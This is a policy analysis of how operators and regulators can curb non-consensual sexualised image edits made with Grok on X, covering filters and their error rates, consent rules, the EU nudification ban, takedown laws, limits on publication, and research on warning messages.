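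A pre-publication check examines the finished picture before anybody receives it, so the wording of the request and the number of steps it took don't matter. The check needs the original for comparison, because someone in a holiday photograph may already have been wearing swimwear. When the check rejects a picture, the operator has already paid to generate it, and every other user waits slightly longer for theirs.

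This check is easy to add to public tagging because Grok's account posts the reply, so the operator can withhold it. An API operator can also check a picture before returning it to the customer's software. The developer of an open-weight model has no chance to check a picture before the user sees it.

Neither check removes the borderline judgements on which Fontana and colleagues disagreed, and no operator seems to have published figures on how much abuse such checks prevent.

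### How often a good filter is wrong

Suppose users send 100,000 image requests, of which 3% are abusive. A filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the lawful ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

The filter blocks 2,850 of the 3,000 abusive requests and misses 150. It also blocks 1,940 of the 97,000 lawful requests, so about 40% of its 4,790 blocks are mistakes. The filter wrongly blocks only 2% of lawful requests, but these mistakes make up a large share of all blocks because lawful requests are so much more common than abusive ones.

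The example is close to what happened in the Fontana study, where the reviewer rejected 42% of the model's flags. If the model missed no abuse, it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the harmless conversations.

The share of mistaken blocks depends heavily on how common abuse is, as the same filter shows at three levels:

| Abusive share of 100,000 requests | Abusive requests stopped | Abusive requests missed | Lawful requests blocked | Mistakes as a share of all blocks |
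|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28,500 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 4.7% |
| 3% | 2,850 | 150 | 1,940 | 40.5% |
| 0.3% | 285 | 15 | 1,994 | 87.5% |

If a filter leads abusers to give up, a growing share of its blocks will be mistakes, even though the filter hasn't changed and the number of lawful users it blocks has barely risen. An operator who looked only at that share might conclude that the filter was failing and switch it off.

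An operator can set the filter to block fewer requests. If it wrongly blocked only 0.5% of lawful requests but caught 80% of abusive ones, it would stop 485 lawful requests instead of 1,940 and miss 600 abusive ones instead of 150. Whether that is better depends on how much worse a sexualised picture of a real person is than a refused edit. The stricter filter seems the right benchmark when Grok will post the picture under the target's own photograph, though the choice hardly matters for requests to turn a pet into a cartoon.

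A filter that catches 95% of prohibited requests can stop a smaller share of offenders, because they can reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried fourteen times would be more likely than not to succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, but a filter that ignores earlier refusals lets persistent users keep guessing. Lawful users also reword refused requests, so repeated attempts justify a closer check rather than an automatic penalty.

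**Appeals.** The 2% average doesn't show who gets blocked. Most people will never notice the filter, but swimwear sellers, dancers, swimmers and people editing their own beach photographs may run into it constantly. Few of them will appeal over one picture, and the rest will reword the request or leave, so a low number of appeals doesn't show that the filter is accurate. The operator can check by having people review a random sample of blocked requests.

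Reviewing all 4,790 blocks at a minute each would take about 80 hours and expose reviewers to distressing material. It makes more sense to refuse the picture automatically, tell the user which rule the request seemed to break, and keep human review for appeals and for cases where a user could lose their account. The reviewer needs the original photograph, the requests and the result, and even then often won't know the most important fact, whether the person in the picture agreed.

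### Requiring consent for a person's likeness

A consensual picture and an abusive one can be identical, so no filter can distinguish them from the image alone. Under a consent rule, the model refuses to make revealing pictures of any real person unless that person has given permission.

One way to do this is enrolment, in which a person proves who they are, perhaps with a live selfie, and chooses who may use their likeness and for what. The model then compares faces in uploaded photographs with the enrolled ones. Enrolment would have protected people on X who had never heard of Grok's editing feature, whereas an opt-out protects only those who know about it and act in time.

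Asking requesters whether they are the person pictured is a much weaker check, because anyone can say yes. Permission also has to be specific, because someone who lets a shop's app show her in a coat has not agreed to anything else.

The drawback is that the operator has to process faces, including those of people who don't use its service. If the rule covered every edit, it would also block political satire, restored family photographs and pictures of the dead. Limiting it to revealing or sexual edits avoids most of that, but the operator then has to use a filter to identify those edits, which brings back the filter's errors.

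### What the EU ban requires

The European Union has since made consent part of its main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI nudification tools to the Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The ban covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material.

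A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the ban if the system exists to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and correct misuse. The second condition would apply to a general image editor like Grok.

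The regulation's preamble lists refusal training, output controls, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider doesn't need a perfect filter, but it would have trouble defending a system that complies with prompts its competitors' systems refuse, so tests like the Reuters one are useful evidence.

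The ban is narrower than X's own rule. The preamble excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, but the ban would not cover many of the bikini pictures of adults that made Grok notorious. A filter built only to satisfy the ban would let them through.

The law also compares the edited image with the original. It covers edits that expose more of the person's body, but not a change of background in an existing nude picture. A check run only on the finished image can't apply this test.

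The ban mainly puts pressure on companies. It also forbids deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, from using one for this purpose. But the original AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who tags Grok for fun probably faces more risk from criminal law than from the ban.

According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine is the higher of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. Many nudification sites are probably small, so they may risk only 7% of a modest turnover.

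Some details of the law are still unsettled. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Before the law passed, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully defined how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide the work (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

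### The investigations of X

Ofcom's investigation of X was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had discovered that users who had not proved their age could still access some pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside X's duties on children's access to harmful content to focus on its duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse. Ofcom has made no findings on either set of duties.

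If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious ongoing cases, a court can order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

Britain has added rules that don't depend on this case. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on new offences covering the tools themselves.

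The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed the case on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. X had filed three annual risk reports, and none mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

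That omission also affects the new ban. The Commission supervises compliance for AI built into very large platforms, and the regulation makes the platform's Digital Services Act risk assessment the starting point. X's reports left the Commission without that starting point for Grok, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches afterwards.

### New rules or better enforcement

Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. ITIF, an American think tank, goes further in *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* and opposes sweeping AI-specific laws, which it argues could restrict lawful expression and treat the same harm differently depending on the tool used. Sexual images of children are already illegal in most countries, and since 2025 it has been a federal crime in the United States to knowingly share intimate images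 of adults without their consent, including AI-made ones. Where a bikini picture doesn't count as an intimate image under that law, ITIF would use harassment and cyberstalking law.

These laws mostly act on individuals after the event, one case at a time, so they are poorly suited to cases where thousands of people make one picture each. But ITIF also says that a service should be responsible for the legality of images its chatbot generates and posts publicly, unlike a tool whose users decide what to distribute. So even on ITIF's view, a company takes on more responsibility by offering public tagging than by offering private chat.

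Opponents of new rules fear restricting too much protected speech, as xAI argues in its lawsuit over a Minnesota law. The law, which took effect on 1 August, prohibits companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph did not show. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In September, a judge refused to suspend the law, largely because xAI had waited so long to ask, but an appeals court put it on hold on 2 October, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The hold lasts while the case continues and doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

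Large penalties give companies a reason to block lawful requests. If the 150 misses in the filter example were all pictures of this kind, and each counted as a violation, the penalties would total $75 million. A company would block far more than 1,940 lawful requests to avoid that. The European test of reasonable safeguards puts less pressure on companies to overblock, but it leaves more room for dispute over what counts as reasonable.

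The argument for a new European rule is strongest for dedicated nudification sites, which fall outside the Digital Services Act's special duties unless they become very large. The Commission could already use that Act against X in January. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban that month, and the Union wrote, passed and began applying one before the Commission had decided the Grok case under the Act.

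The new ban also needs to be enforced. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that an analysis commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools. It is too early to judge the ban from one afternoon, although the sites' operators had known the date since July.

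## Limiting where the output appears and how long it stays

Even a good filter lets some abusive pictures through, so the harm also depends on who sees them. On X, Grok made each picture and published it in the same step. An operator can instead show the picture only to the requester and treat publication as a separate decision.

Nobody seems to have tested most ways of limiting where a public image model's output appears or how long it stays up, so we have to infer their likely effects from the rewards and risks they change. Researchers have measured removal, though, and the results for X are poor.

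### Adding a step before publication

The operator can send the picture only to the person who asked for it, for example in a direct message. This removes the ready-made audience, but someone who wants a picture to keep still gets one. The requester can also save the picture and post it, but only under their own account name instead of Grok's, which raises their risk a little and weakens the excuse that Grok did it. The request stays in the thread unless the operator hides it too, and a crude request under someone's photograph can be degrading even without a picture.

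A lighter version shows the requester a draft with a button to post it. This adds one tap for someone turning a car black. Someone determined to humiliate a colleague will press the button, but people who asked on impulse see the result before anyone else does. The button restores some of the gap between making a picture and sharing it that Fontana and colleagues describe in the older script. It also gives the operator a record that the user chose to publish that picture, which makes a suspension easier to justify.

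The operator can also hold pictures of real people for a time, such as an hour, before they appear. Much of the reward in a fast-moving thread is the immediate reaction, and after an hour the joke may be stale. Deciding whether a picture shows a real person is difficult, but a cruder rule that holds any edit of a photograph from somebody else's post would catch many of these pictures. The operator knows where the photograph came from without examining anyone's face. Users could evade the rule by saving the photograph and uploading it again.

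Delaying a post helps only if someone reviews the image before it appears. Moderators could not have checked every image at the peak of the surge, when Grok's account posted nearly 600,000 in a day. At one minute per image, that would have taken about 10,000 hours, or 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. The operator could instead notify the person who posted the original photograph and let them reject the edit. The notice should probably not display the edit unless they ask to see it, to avoid showing abuse to its target.

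### Letting other people block the model

X launched its edit button without an opt-out, so Roboin could only suggest that users ask others not to edit their pictures, perhaps in their profiles.

X later added a toggle to the menu for uploading pictures, which Social Media Today says stops Grok from making new versions of what the user uploads. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* reports that users noticed it in the iPhone app before X or xAI had announced it.

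The toggle forces an abuser to find another copy of the photograph or another tool. It also removes an excuse, because nobody can claim that a person who switched editing off didn't mind. But an unannounced setting protects few people, and only the uploader controls this one. If the uploader is someone else, such as a friend, a school or a newspaper, the person pictured has no say.

A better default would block edits of other people's photographs until the poster allows them. People who enjoy having their pictures altered could switch editing on, and everyone else would be protected even if they didn't know the feature existed. X would lose many harmless edits, which may be why it chose the opposite default.

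A platform could also let whoever starts a thread block the model from replying in it. This would help people whose replies are filling up with requests about them, regardless of who took the photographs. However, a politician who posts something false could use the block to keep out fact-checks. Blocking only pictures would avoid most of that problem, because Grok could still answer questions in text.

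### Resharing limits and labels

If a picture does appear in public, the operator can turn off reposting for it and keep it out of recommendations. This reduces the reward for someone hoping for a large following. These restrictions would make little difference for most pictures if they spread as little as Grok's text replies. Readers can also still take screenshots.

Labelling a picture as AI-altered mainly reduces the reward for deception. Labels help with a fake photograph of an arrest, because the harm depends on people believing it. When Grok posts a sexualised edit directly below the original, readers already know it is fake, but the target is still humiliated. The label might even support the excuse that nobody got hurt.

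A label could also name the account that made the request. People who saw a copy outside the thread would then know who requested it, which should raise the perceived risk for anyone who cares about their reputation. Some users would welcome the credit, and others would crop out the label. An invisible mark that only the operator can read might survive cropping and still help to trace a copy.

### Midjourney's public channels on Discord

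Midjourney also runs in public, but it handles some pictures differently. People can use it through Discord, a chat service made up of communities called servers, each with its own channels. When someone types a request in a public channel, Midjourney's bot posts the pictures where everyone in that channel can see them.

Midjourney's *Keeping Your Creations Private* calls the service an "open-by-default community". Any picture can appear on the website's Explore page, even one made in a private Discord server or a direct message with the bot. Midjourney's *Stealth Mode* describes a setting that hides pictures on the website. Only subscribers to the Pro and Mega plans can use it, and it does not hide anything made in a public Discord channel.

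This default is at least as public as Grok's, but the audience is different. People in a Midjourney channel are mostly there to make pictures, and the person in a photograph is unlikely to be among them. Grok's replies appeared under the target's own post, where her followers could see them.

Midjourney also generates images without publishing them when a request looks risky. Its *Discord Overview* explains that certain words or phrases make the resulting images "ephemeral", so that only the requester can see them and they vanish when the page refreshes. To show them to others, the requester has to use a second command. Ordinary requests are unaffected, so this is much less disruptive than sending every picture privately.

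The trigger depends on the wording of the request, so it misses the same kinds of cases as any keyword rule. The guide also mentions no further check when someone uses the second command, so the system delays a person who wants an audience but doesn't stop them. Midjourney has published no figures on how often people reveal these images.

Discord server owners also have some control. *Invite the Midjourney Bot to Your Server*, a copy of Midjourney's guide for them, covers restricting the bot to chosen channels. A community can therefore set aside one channel for making pictures and keep the bot out of its conversations. A thread author on X would need roughly the same ability to exclude a bot.

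Midjourney's design is weakest at removal. A user can "trash" a picture, which removes it from Discord and the user's own pages, but other people may still find it on the Explore page or open it with its address. Users can't permanently delete individual pictures.

### Whether the public should see the results

Because the posts were public, outsiders could count the abuse without X's help, and every estimate of the January surge relied on this. The Guardian reported that a single doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected roughly 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The sample was too small to show how common the abuse was across X, but it did show how people went about it.

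It also showed users coaching one another on how to word their requests. Hiding Grok's replies would not end the coaching, since Indicator cites a report of Telegram users exchanging similar tips. But people have to look for a Telegram group, whereas a thread on X may appear in their feed.

Abuse that is publicly visible can still be hard to measure reliably. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh, head of tech research at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, writes that X blocked his organisation's research into the abuse. X also refused the data request from Fontana and colleagues.

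Bystanders can be useful guardians if their reports have an immediate effect. X knows which account posted the original photograph, so it could hide an edited picture as soon as that account objects, without asking for proof of identity. A moderator could then decide whether to restore the picture. Politicians would use this to hide cartoons of themselves for a few hours, but that seems tolerable.

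The case for private delivery seems stronger for edited photographs of real people. An operator can give researchers counts and samples without showing each picture to the target's followers, and the target can't undo being humiliated. X seems unlikely to share this data voluntarily, so regulators would probably have to require it.

### How long the pictures stayed up

The Center for Countering Digital Hate checked which of the 101 sexualised images of children in its random sample remained accessible. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January, when every image in the sample was at least six days old.

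The sample is small, so sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 38%. If 29% of all the estimated 23,000 images were still up, that would be roughly 6,700. The other 72 images in the sample were gone, but the figures don't show whether X or the requesters removed them, or how many people saw them first. X had more reason to remove these images than any others, so images of adults may well have stayed up longer.

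Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that some images from removed posts could still be opened at their direct URLs. A social network can store a picture separately from the post that displays it, so anyone with the picture's URL can still open it after the post is deleted. To remove the picture, the operator has to delete the stored file as well.

### Privacy reports and copyright reports

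Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, ran the audit in which X removed images reported for copyright but none reported as non-consensual nudity. The researchers generated nude images of five invented women, checked that none resembled a real person, and posted each image once from each of ten new accounts, for 50 posts in all. They reported 25 posts under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright violations, posing as the women pictured.

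X completed all 25 copyright removals within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It never responded to the other reports. X temporarily suspended all five accounts that had received copyright complaints. The other five accounts faced no penalty, although X's policy called for immediate and permanent suspension.

The privacy reports may have been harder to judge. X allows consensual adult content, and these posts carried ordinary pornography hashtags, so a moderator had no sign of a problem except the report. X's nudity form also asked for official identification, which nobody can honestly supply for an invented woman. A real victim might have had more success. These difficulties still don't explain why X answered none of the reports.

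An edit by Grok should be easier to judge, because the moderator can see the original photograph and the request in the same thread.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a working privacy process. Usually only the person who took a photograph can report it, and X gives that person's name, email address and street address to the user who posted the image. Someone hiding from an abusive former partner can't safely file such a report. Li and colleagues reported exact copies of their own images, so the experiment does not show how X would treat a copyright claim against an edited version of someone's selfie.

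In an earlier trial, the researchers found that X removed the copy they reported but left identical copies online, even those posted by the same account. A victim would have to find and report every copy.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 US law that made knowingly sharing such images a federal crime, also requires platforms to let people request removal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules. Since 19 May 2026, according to the FTC (2026), platforms have had to remove an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

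X removed every image in the copyright group in about half that time, so the deadline is achievable. Li, the experiment's lead author, similarly concludes in Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." Li also warns that a law requiring fast removal may lead platforms to remove lawful material.

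Even 48 hours is slow for a public thread. Li and colleagues cite research showing that online content peaks within 30 hours and that popular hashtags lose attention after 17 hours. A platform could therefore meet every deadline and still let requesters reach most of the audience they wanted. The duty also covers only intimate images, which may exclude many of the bikini edits. It extends only to identical copies, but Grok can make a slightly different picture in seconds.

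The TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly covers services that provide a forum for user-generated content, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The FTC seems to read that broadly. It says it sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which appeared to have no process for requesting removal. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the FTC had earlier sent reminders to large platforms, including X.

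As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have sued any platform over a missed removal. In September it was still explaining how to report platforms that miss the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). But federal authorities have used the Act against publishers, seizing two domains that carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. The law's effect on people who make the images looks weaker. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) found in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that new American regulation did not suppress activity on three forums.

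The duty begins only when somebody sends a request, so victims still have to search for pictures of themselves, document them and check whether they come back. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had been through this for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* and concluded that the platforms' own processes added to the harm. The FTC suggests numbering each request and updating victims on its progress, which would at least confirm that the request had arrived.

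X could take over much of the searching for pictures that Grok made. It could keep a digital fingerprint of each picture, a short code computed from the image, and use it to find copies on the network after one successful report. Editing a copy can defeat this matching, but X could also record which photograph Grok edited to make each picture. One report could then lead moderators to every other version Grok had made from that photograph.

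## Warning messages at the moment of the request

A warning appears before the model acts on a request, whereas a target may only be able to ask for removal after other people have seen the picture. The user can still choose to continue, but the warning removes the excuse of not knowing the rule and may make the act seem riskier by stating that it is illegal or traceable. Having to read a screen and press a button also interrupts an impulse and gives the user a few seconds to reconsider.

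A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken refusal by a filter. A swimwear shop that is wrongly warned about an edit can click once and still get its picture, whereas a refusal would leave it without one. An operator can therefore warn people on weaker evidence than it would need to refuse them.

### Experiments with fake pornography sites

Most of the experimental evidence comes from Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues. They ran a working bodybuilding website called GetFit, advertised it to young Australian men on social media, and placed fake advertisements for pornography on it. Anyone who clicked on one became a participant without knowing it. A program randomly sent each participant either straight to the entrance page of a fake pornography site or to a full-screen warning first. The researchers, who call this kind of decoy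 a honeypot, recorded who tried to enter the site.

Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, tested four warnings on people who clicked on an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, one warning stated that viewers might come to find children arousing, and another concerned harm to the women pictured. The third stated that police could obtain IP addresses to track users, and the fourth that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. Without a warning, 73% of people tried to enter the site, compared with 48% of those who saw the warning about arrest. This is a fall of about a third, although NSCR's review described it as a halving of visits.

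The next trial came closer to image abuse. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised a site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning read, "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18," and carried the endorsement of Australia's online safety regulator. Some people saw only the text, while others also saw a nine-second animation of a man uploading an image and getting arrested. The 528 participants were probably almost all men aged 18 to 32, the group the advertising targeted. Both warnings reduced attempts to enter the site, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

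In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) again studied "barely legal" pornography, comparing a deterrent warning with therapeutic messages that encourage people to seek help. All the messages worked, and adding a picture to the therapeutic message did not make it more effective.

| Trial | What people saw first | People | Tried to enter |
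|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No warning | 100 | 73% |
| 2021 | Harm to viewers or to the women pictured (two warnings) | 139 | At most 62% |
| 2021 | Police can track users | 81 | About 50% |
| 2021 | Possible illegality and arrest | 99 | 48% |
| 2022 | No warning | 102 | 60% |
| 2022 | Sharing is a crime, text only | 177 | 43% |
| 2022 | Sharing is a crime, with animation | 249 | 38% |
| 2024 | No warning | 100 | About 73% |
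| 2024 | Deterrent warning with a picture | 117 | 35% |
| 2024 | Therapeutic warning, text only | 120 | About 40% |
| 2024 | Therapeutic warning with a picture | 137 | 47% |

The unwarned group in the 2024 trial may be the same 100 people as in the 2021 trial, since the two groups match in size and apparent rate of entry. If so, the trials are not independent, and anything unusual about that group affects both.

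CrimeSolutions rates the warnings "Effective" based on the 2021 and 2022 trials. These trials are unusually good evidence for this field because they randomly assigned unsuspecting participants. But the same team ran them on the same website, and the comparison group saw no extra screen, so some people may have left because of the interruption rather than what the warning said. The four warnings tested in 2021 had somewhat different effects, which suggests that wording matters, but the groups were small enough that they could differ by chance.

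In the 2022 data, 79 of the 177 people who saw the text warning left at that point. Of the 98 who continued, 78% tried to enter the site, compared with 64% of the unwarned people who reached the same page. The warning seems to have turned away the less determined people, as one would expect if it works mainly on opportunistic offenders.

Trying to enter a site is also very different from uploading a picture. Some participants may only have been curious about the pornography, and the reference to people who look under 18 may have made them fear that the site contained child abuse material. A warning about editing an adult's holiday photograph would not cause that fear.

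### Warnings on Pornhub and Google

In February 2021, Pornhub began warning British users who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a chatbot, reThink, which directed them to Stop It Now, a confidential service run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports about 4.4 million warnings up to August 2023. It also reports that the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times, but the partners' records conflict, and the 4.4 million total relies on a lower count of 2.2 million chatbot appearances.

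The share of searches that triggered a warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021, when only the warning was in place, to 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was also running. In July 2023 Pornhub switched the chatbot off for about a month but kept the warning, and the share was 0.088%. That partial rebound is the best sign that the chatbot itself had some effect, though Pornhub had also changed the warning's wording in May and June.

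About 82% of sessions with a flagged search had only one. Scanlan and colleagues call this the "desist" group, but many of these people might have searched once and stopped without any warning. The evaluation had no randomised control group and no data from before the warnings began, so it can't show how many stopped because of the warning. A session also covers only one browser on one device, so a person who returned in a private window would count as someone new.

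Very few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot received 1,656 requests for information, about one for every 1,700 times it appeared, and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website came directly from it.

In February 2025, Google replaced a search warning that mainly told people how to report child sexual abuse material with one that emphasised the consequences of looking for it and offered help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million search sessions to compare nine countries that got the new warning with five that had no warning before or after the change. With the new warning, the share of sessions with a further search of this kind was 3.8 percentage points lower than it would have been with the old one.

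Google did not assign the warnings at random, and news of a politician's arrest in Denmark temporarily distorted the comparison. The study also measured only the gain from a better warning, so having any warning at all could have a larger effect. Neither evaluation could show whether people who stopped had gone elsewhere.

### Where warnings had little effect

Warning banners had more mixed results in the decoy-computer experiments that NSCR reviewed. The setting may explain part of the difference. An intruder has usually put in some work and broken a rule by the time the banner appears, whereas a man browsing a fitness website has only clicked on an advertisement. Someone tagging a model under a photograph seems more like the man on the fitness website, at least the first time.

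*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports a large trial on Pigg Party, a Japanese avatar chat app, that gives more reason for caution. The researchers used software to identify users who seemed likely to break the app's rules against sexual grooming or to become victims. They randomly assigned more than 24,000 of these users to a group that could receive a message about the rules or to one that received nothing. Violations among women fell by 22% in the first two weeks, and the effect lasted about twelve weeks, but there was no significant effect among men.

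That matters for Grok, since most of the people requesting images appeared to be male. But the Pigg Party message did not arrive at the moment of an offence, and it was deliberately vague, because the same text went to potential offenders and potential victims. It told users that their way of playing might lead to trouble. Prichard's warnings named a crime or a consequence, and they deterred a group that was probably almost entirely male. The contrast is a reason to make warnings direct, though the two settings differ in too many ways to prove that direct warnings work better.

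*Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* (Bailey, Allen and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with people arrested for viewing indecent images of children. Most said they had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one said they ignored it or closed the page. However, anyone whom a warning had stopped early would be much less likely to appear in such a sample.

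### Wording, placement and repetition

Prichard and colleagues draw on decades of research into warnings on machinery, medicines and poisons. People are more likely to comply with a message that is:

- noticeable, with colours, symbols and signal words that match the danger;
- short and specific about the harm and how to avoid it;
- believable, and from a source people trust.

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation bases its warnings on four points from its research with arrested offenders: the act is a crime, it harms children, it has consequences, and help is available. *The power of warnings to prevent online child sexual abuse* (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026) estimates that technology companies displayed the charity's warnings at least 70 million times in 2024 and 2025. About 1% of these displays led to a click for help. This count can't show how many people stopped, although the charity describes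 all 70 million displays as intercepted attempts to cause harm.

Its records are better evidence of how a warning's layout affects whether people click for help. During the Covid pandemic, Google redesigned its British warning and accidentally removed the link to Stop It Now. Visits from the warning dropped from about 200 a week to none, then recovered when Google restored the link. On Bing, the share of British users who clicked for help rose by 47% after Microsoft made the offer clearer and moved the warning to the top of the page.

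The best message may depend on the aim. Warnings about police and the law did best at keeping people out of the 2021 decoy site. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested messages on Ahmia, a dark web search engine, and measured clicks for help instead. Every message with real content drew more clicks than a neutral one, and a message about harm drew the most. Because everyone saw a message and only its content varied, this comparison isolates the effect of content, which the honeypot trials could not do. It doesn't show whether people stopped searching.

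Clicks on the warning at Mega, a cloud storage company, have become less frequent since the warning launched in May 2024, and requests to the reThink chatbot fell faster than the number of times it appeared. Smith and colleagues suspect that users have grown used to the warnings. The people most willing to seek help may also have clicked already, in which case the warnings may still deter others as well as before.

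Changing a warning's wording seems to help. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways*, a report on the Ahmia project, attributes a rise in the click rate from around 9% to around 16% to redesigning and rotating the warnings. In *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology*, a study of software that blocks abuse material, some participants wanted to be able to change the message so they would not become "numb" to it. On Pigg Party, women who had received the message three times showed no significant improvement, although they may have been the most persistent offenders.

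### Warnings inside a generative tool

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested warnings against misuse in a generative AI tool. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation plans to experiment with different warnings in the AI sector before its project ends in June 2027, but has no results yet.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest study, although it concerns a different problem from misuse. It tested a browser extension that flagged possible problems in conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, most often facts the chatbot might have invented. Forty-five people used the extension for two weeks, with the flags hidden in the first week and visible in the second. Nearly all reported greater awareness of AI's risks, but their behaviour did not clearly change. The extension flagged about 44% of responses, far more often than a misuse warning should appear,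 and its users weren't trying to harm anyone.

A closer precedent is *Reconsidering Tweets*, a 2022 study of Twitter (now X) cited by Takano and colleagues. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico found that intervening while people were writing posts reduced offensive content. An abusive request to Grok is also a post written in a reply box, so X could show a warning there.

If such a warning worked as well as the text message in the 2022 honeypot trial, it would deter about 28% of the people who would otherwise go ahead. Among the 669 users who appear only once in the Fontana study, that would have prevented about 190 of the 1,526 cases. Suspending those users afterwards would have prevented none of these 190. The estimate is only illustrative, since a person angry at someone in a thread may react quite differently from a man looking for pornography.

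A generative tool can give more specific warnings than a search engine can. X knows whether a photograph came from another person's post, what the user has typed, and what others in the thread have already requested. It could tell the user, "Someone else posted this photograph. Sexualising a real person without consent breaks our rules, and we record your account with this request." This warning counters the excuse "I didn't know", and it is true everywhere, whereas a claim that every bikini edit is a crime would be false in many places. The reminder about records may add less deterrence than it did in the honeypot trials, because the user is already posting under an account name. It will also be less effective if users can see that X rarely punishes anyone.

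X would have to be selective about when it shows a warning. In the Fontana data, about 97% of the conversations with an image were not confirmed abuse, so a warning on every edit would mostly get people used to clicking past it. The nine heaviest users would have seen the same message dozens of times. If someone has already ignored the warning once or twice, a refusal makes more sense than another warning.

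In a private chat, the natural time to show a warning is when the user uploads a photograph of a person. API requests are sent by software, so there may be nobody to read a warning. The operator can require developers to display one in their own apps, but a business that sells sexualised images has a strong incentive to leave it out.

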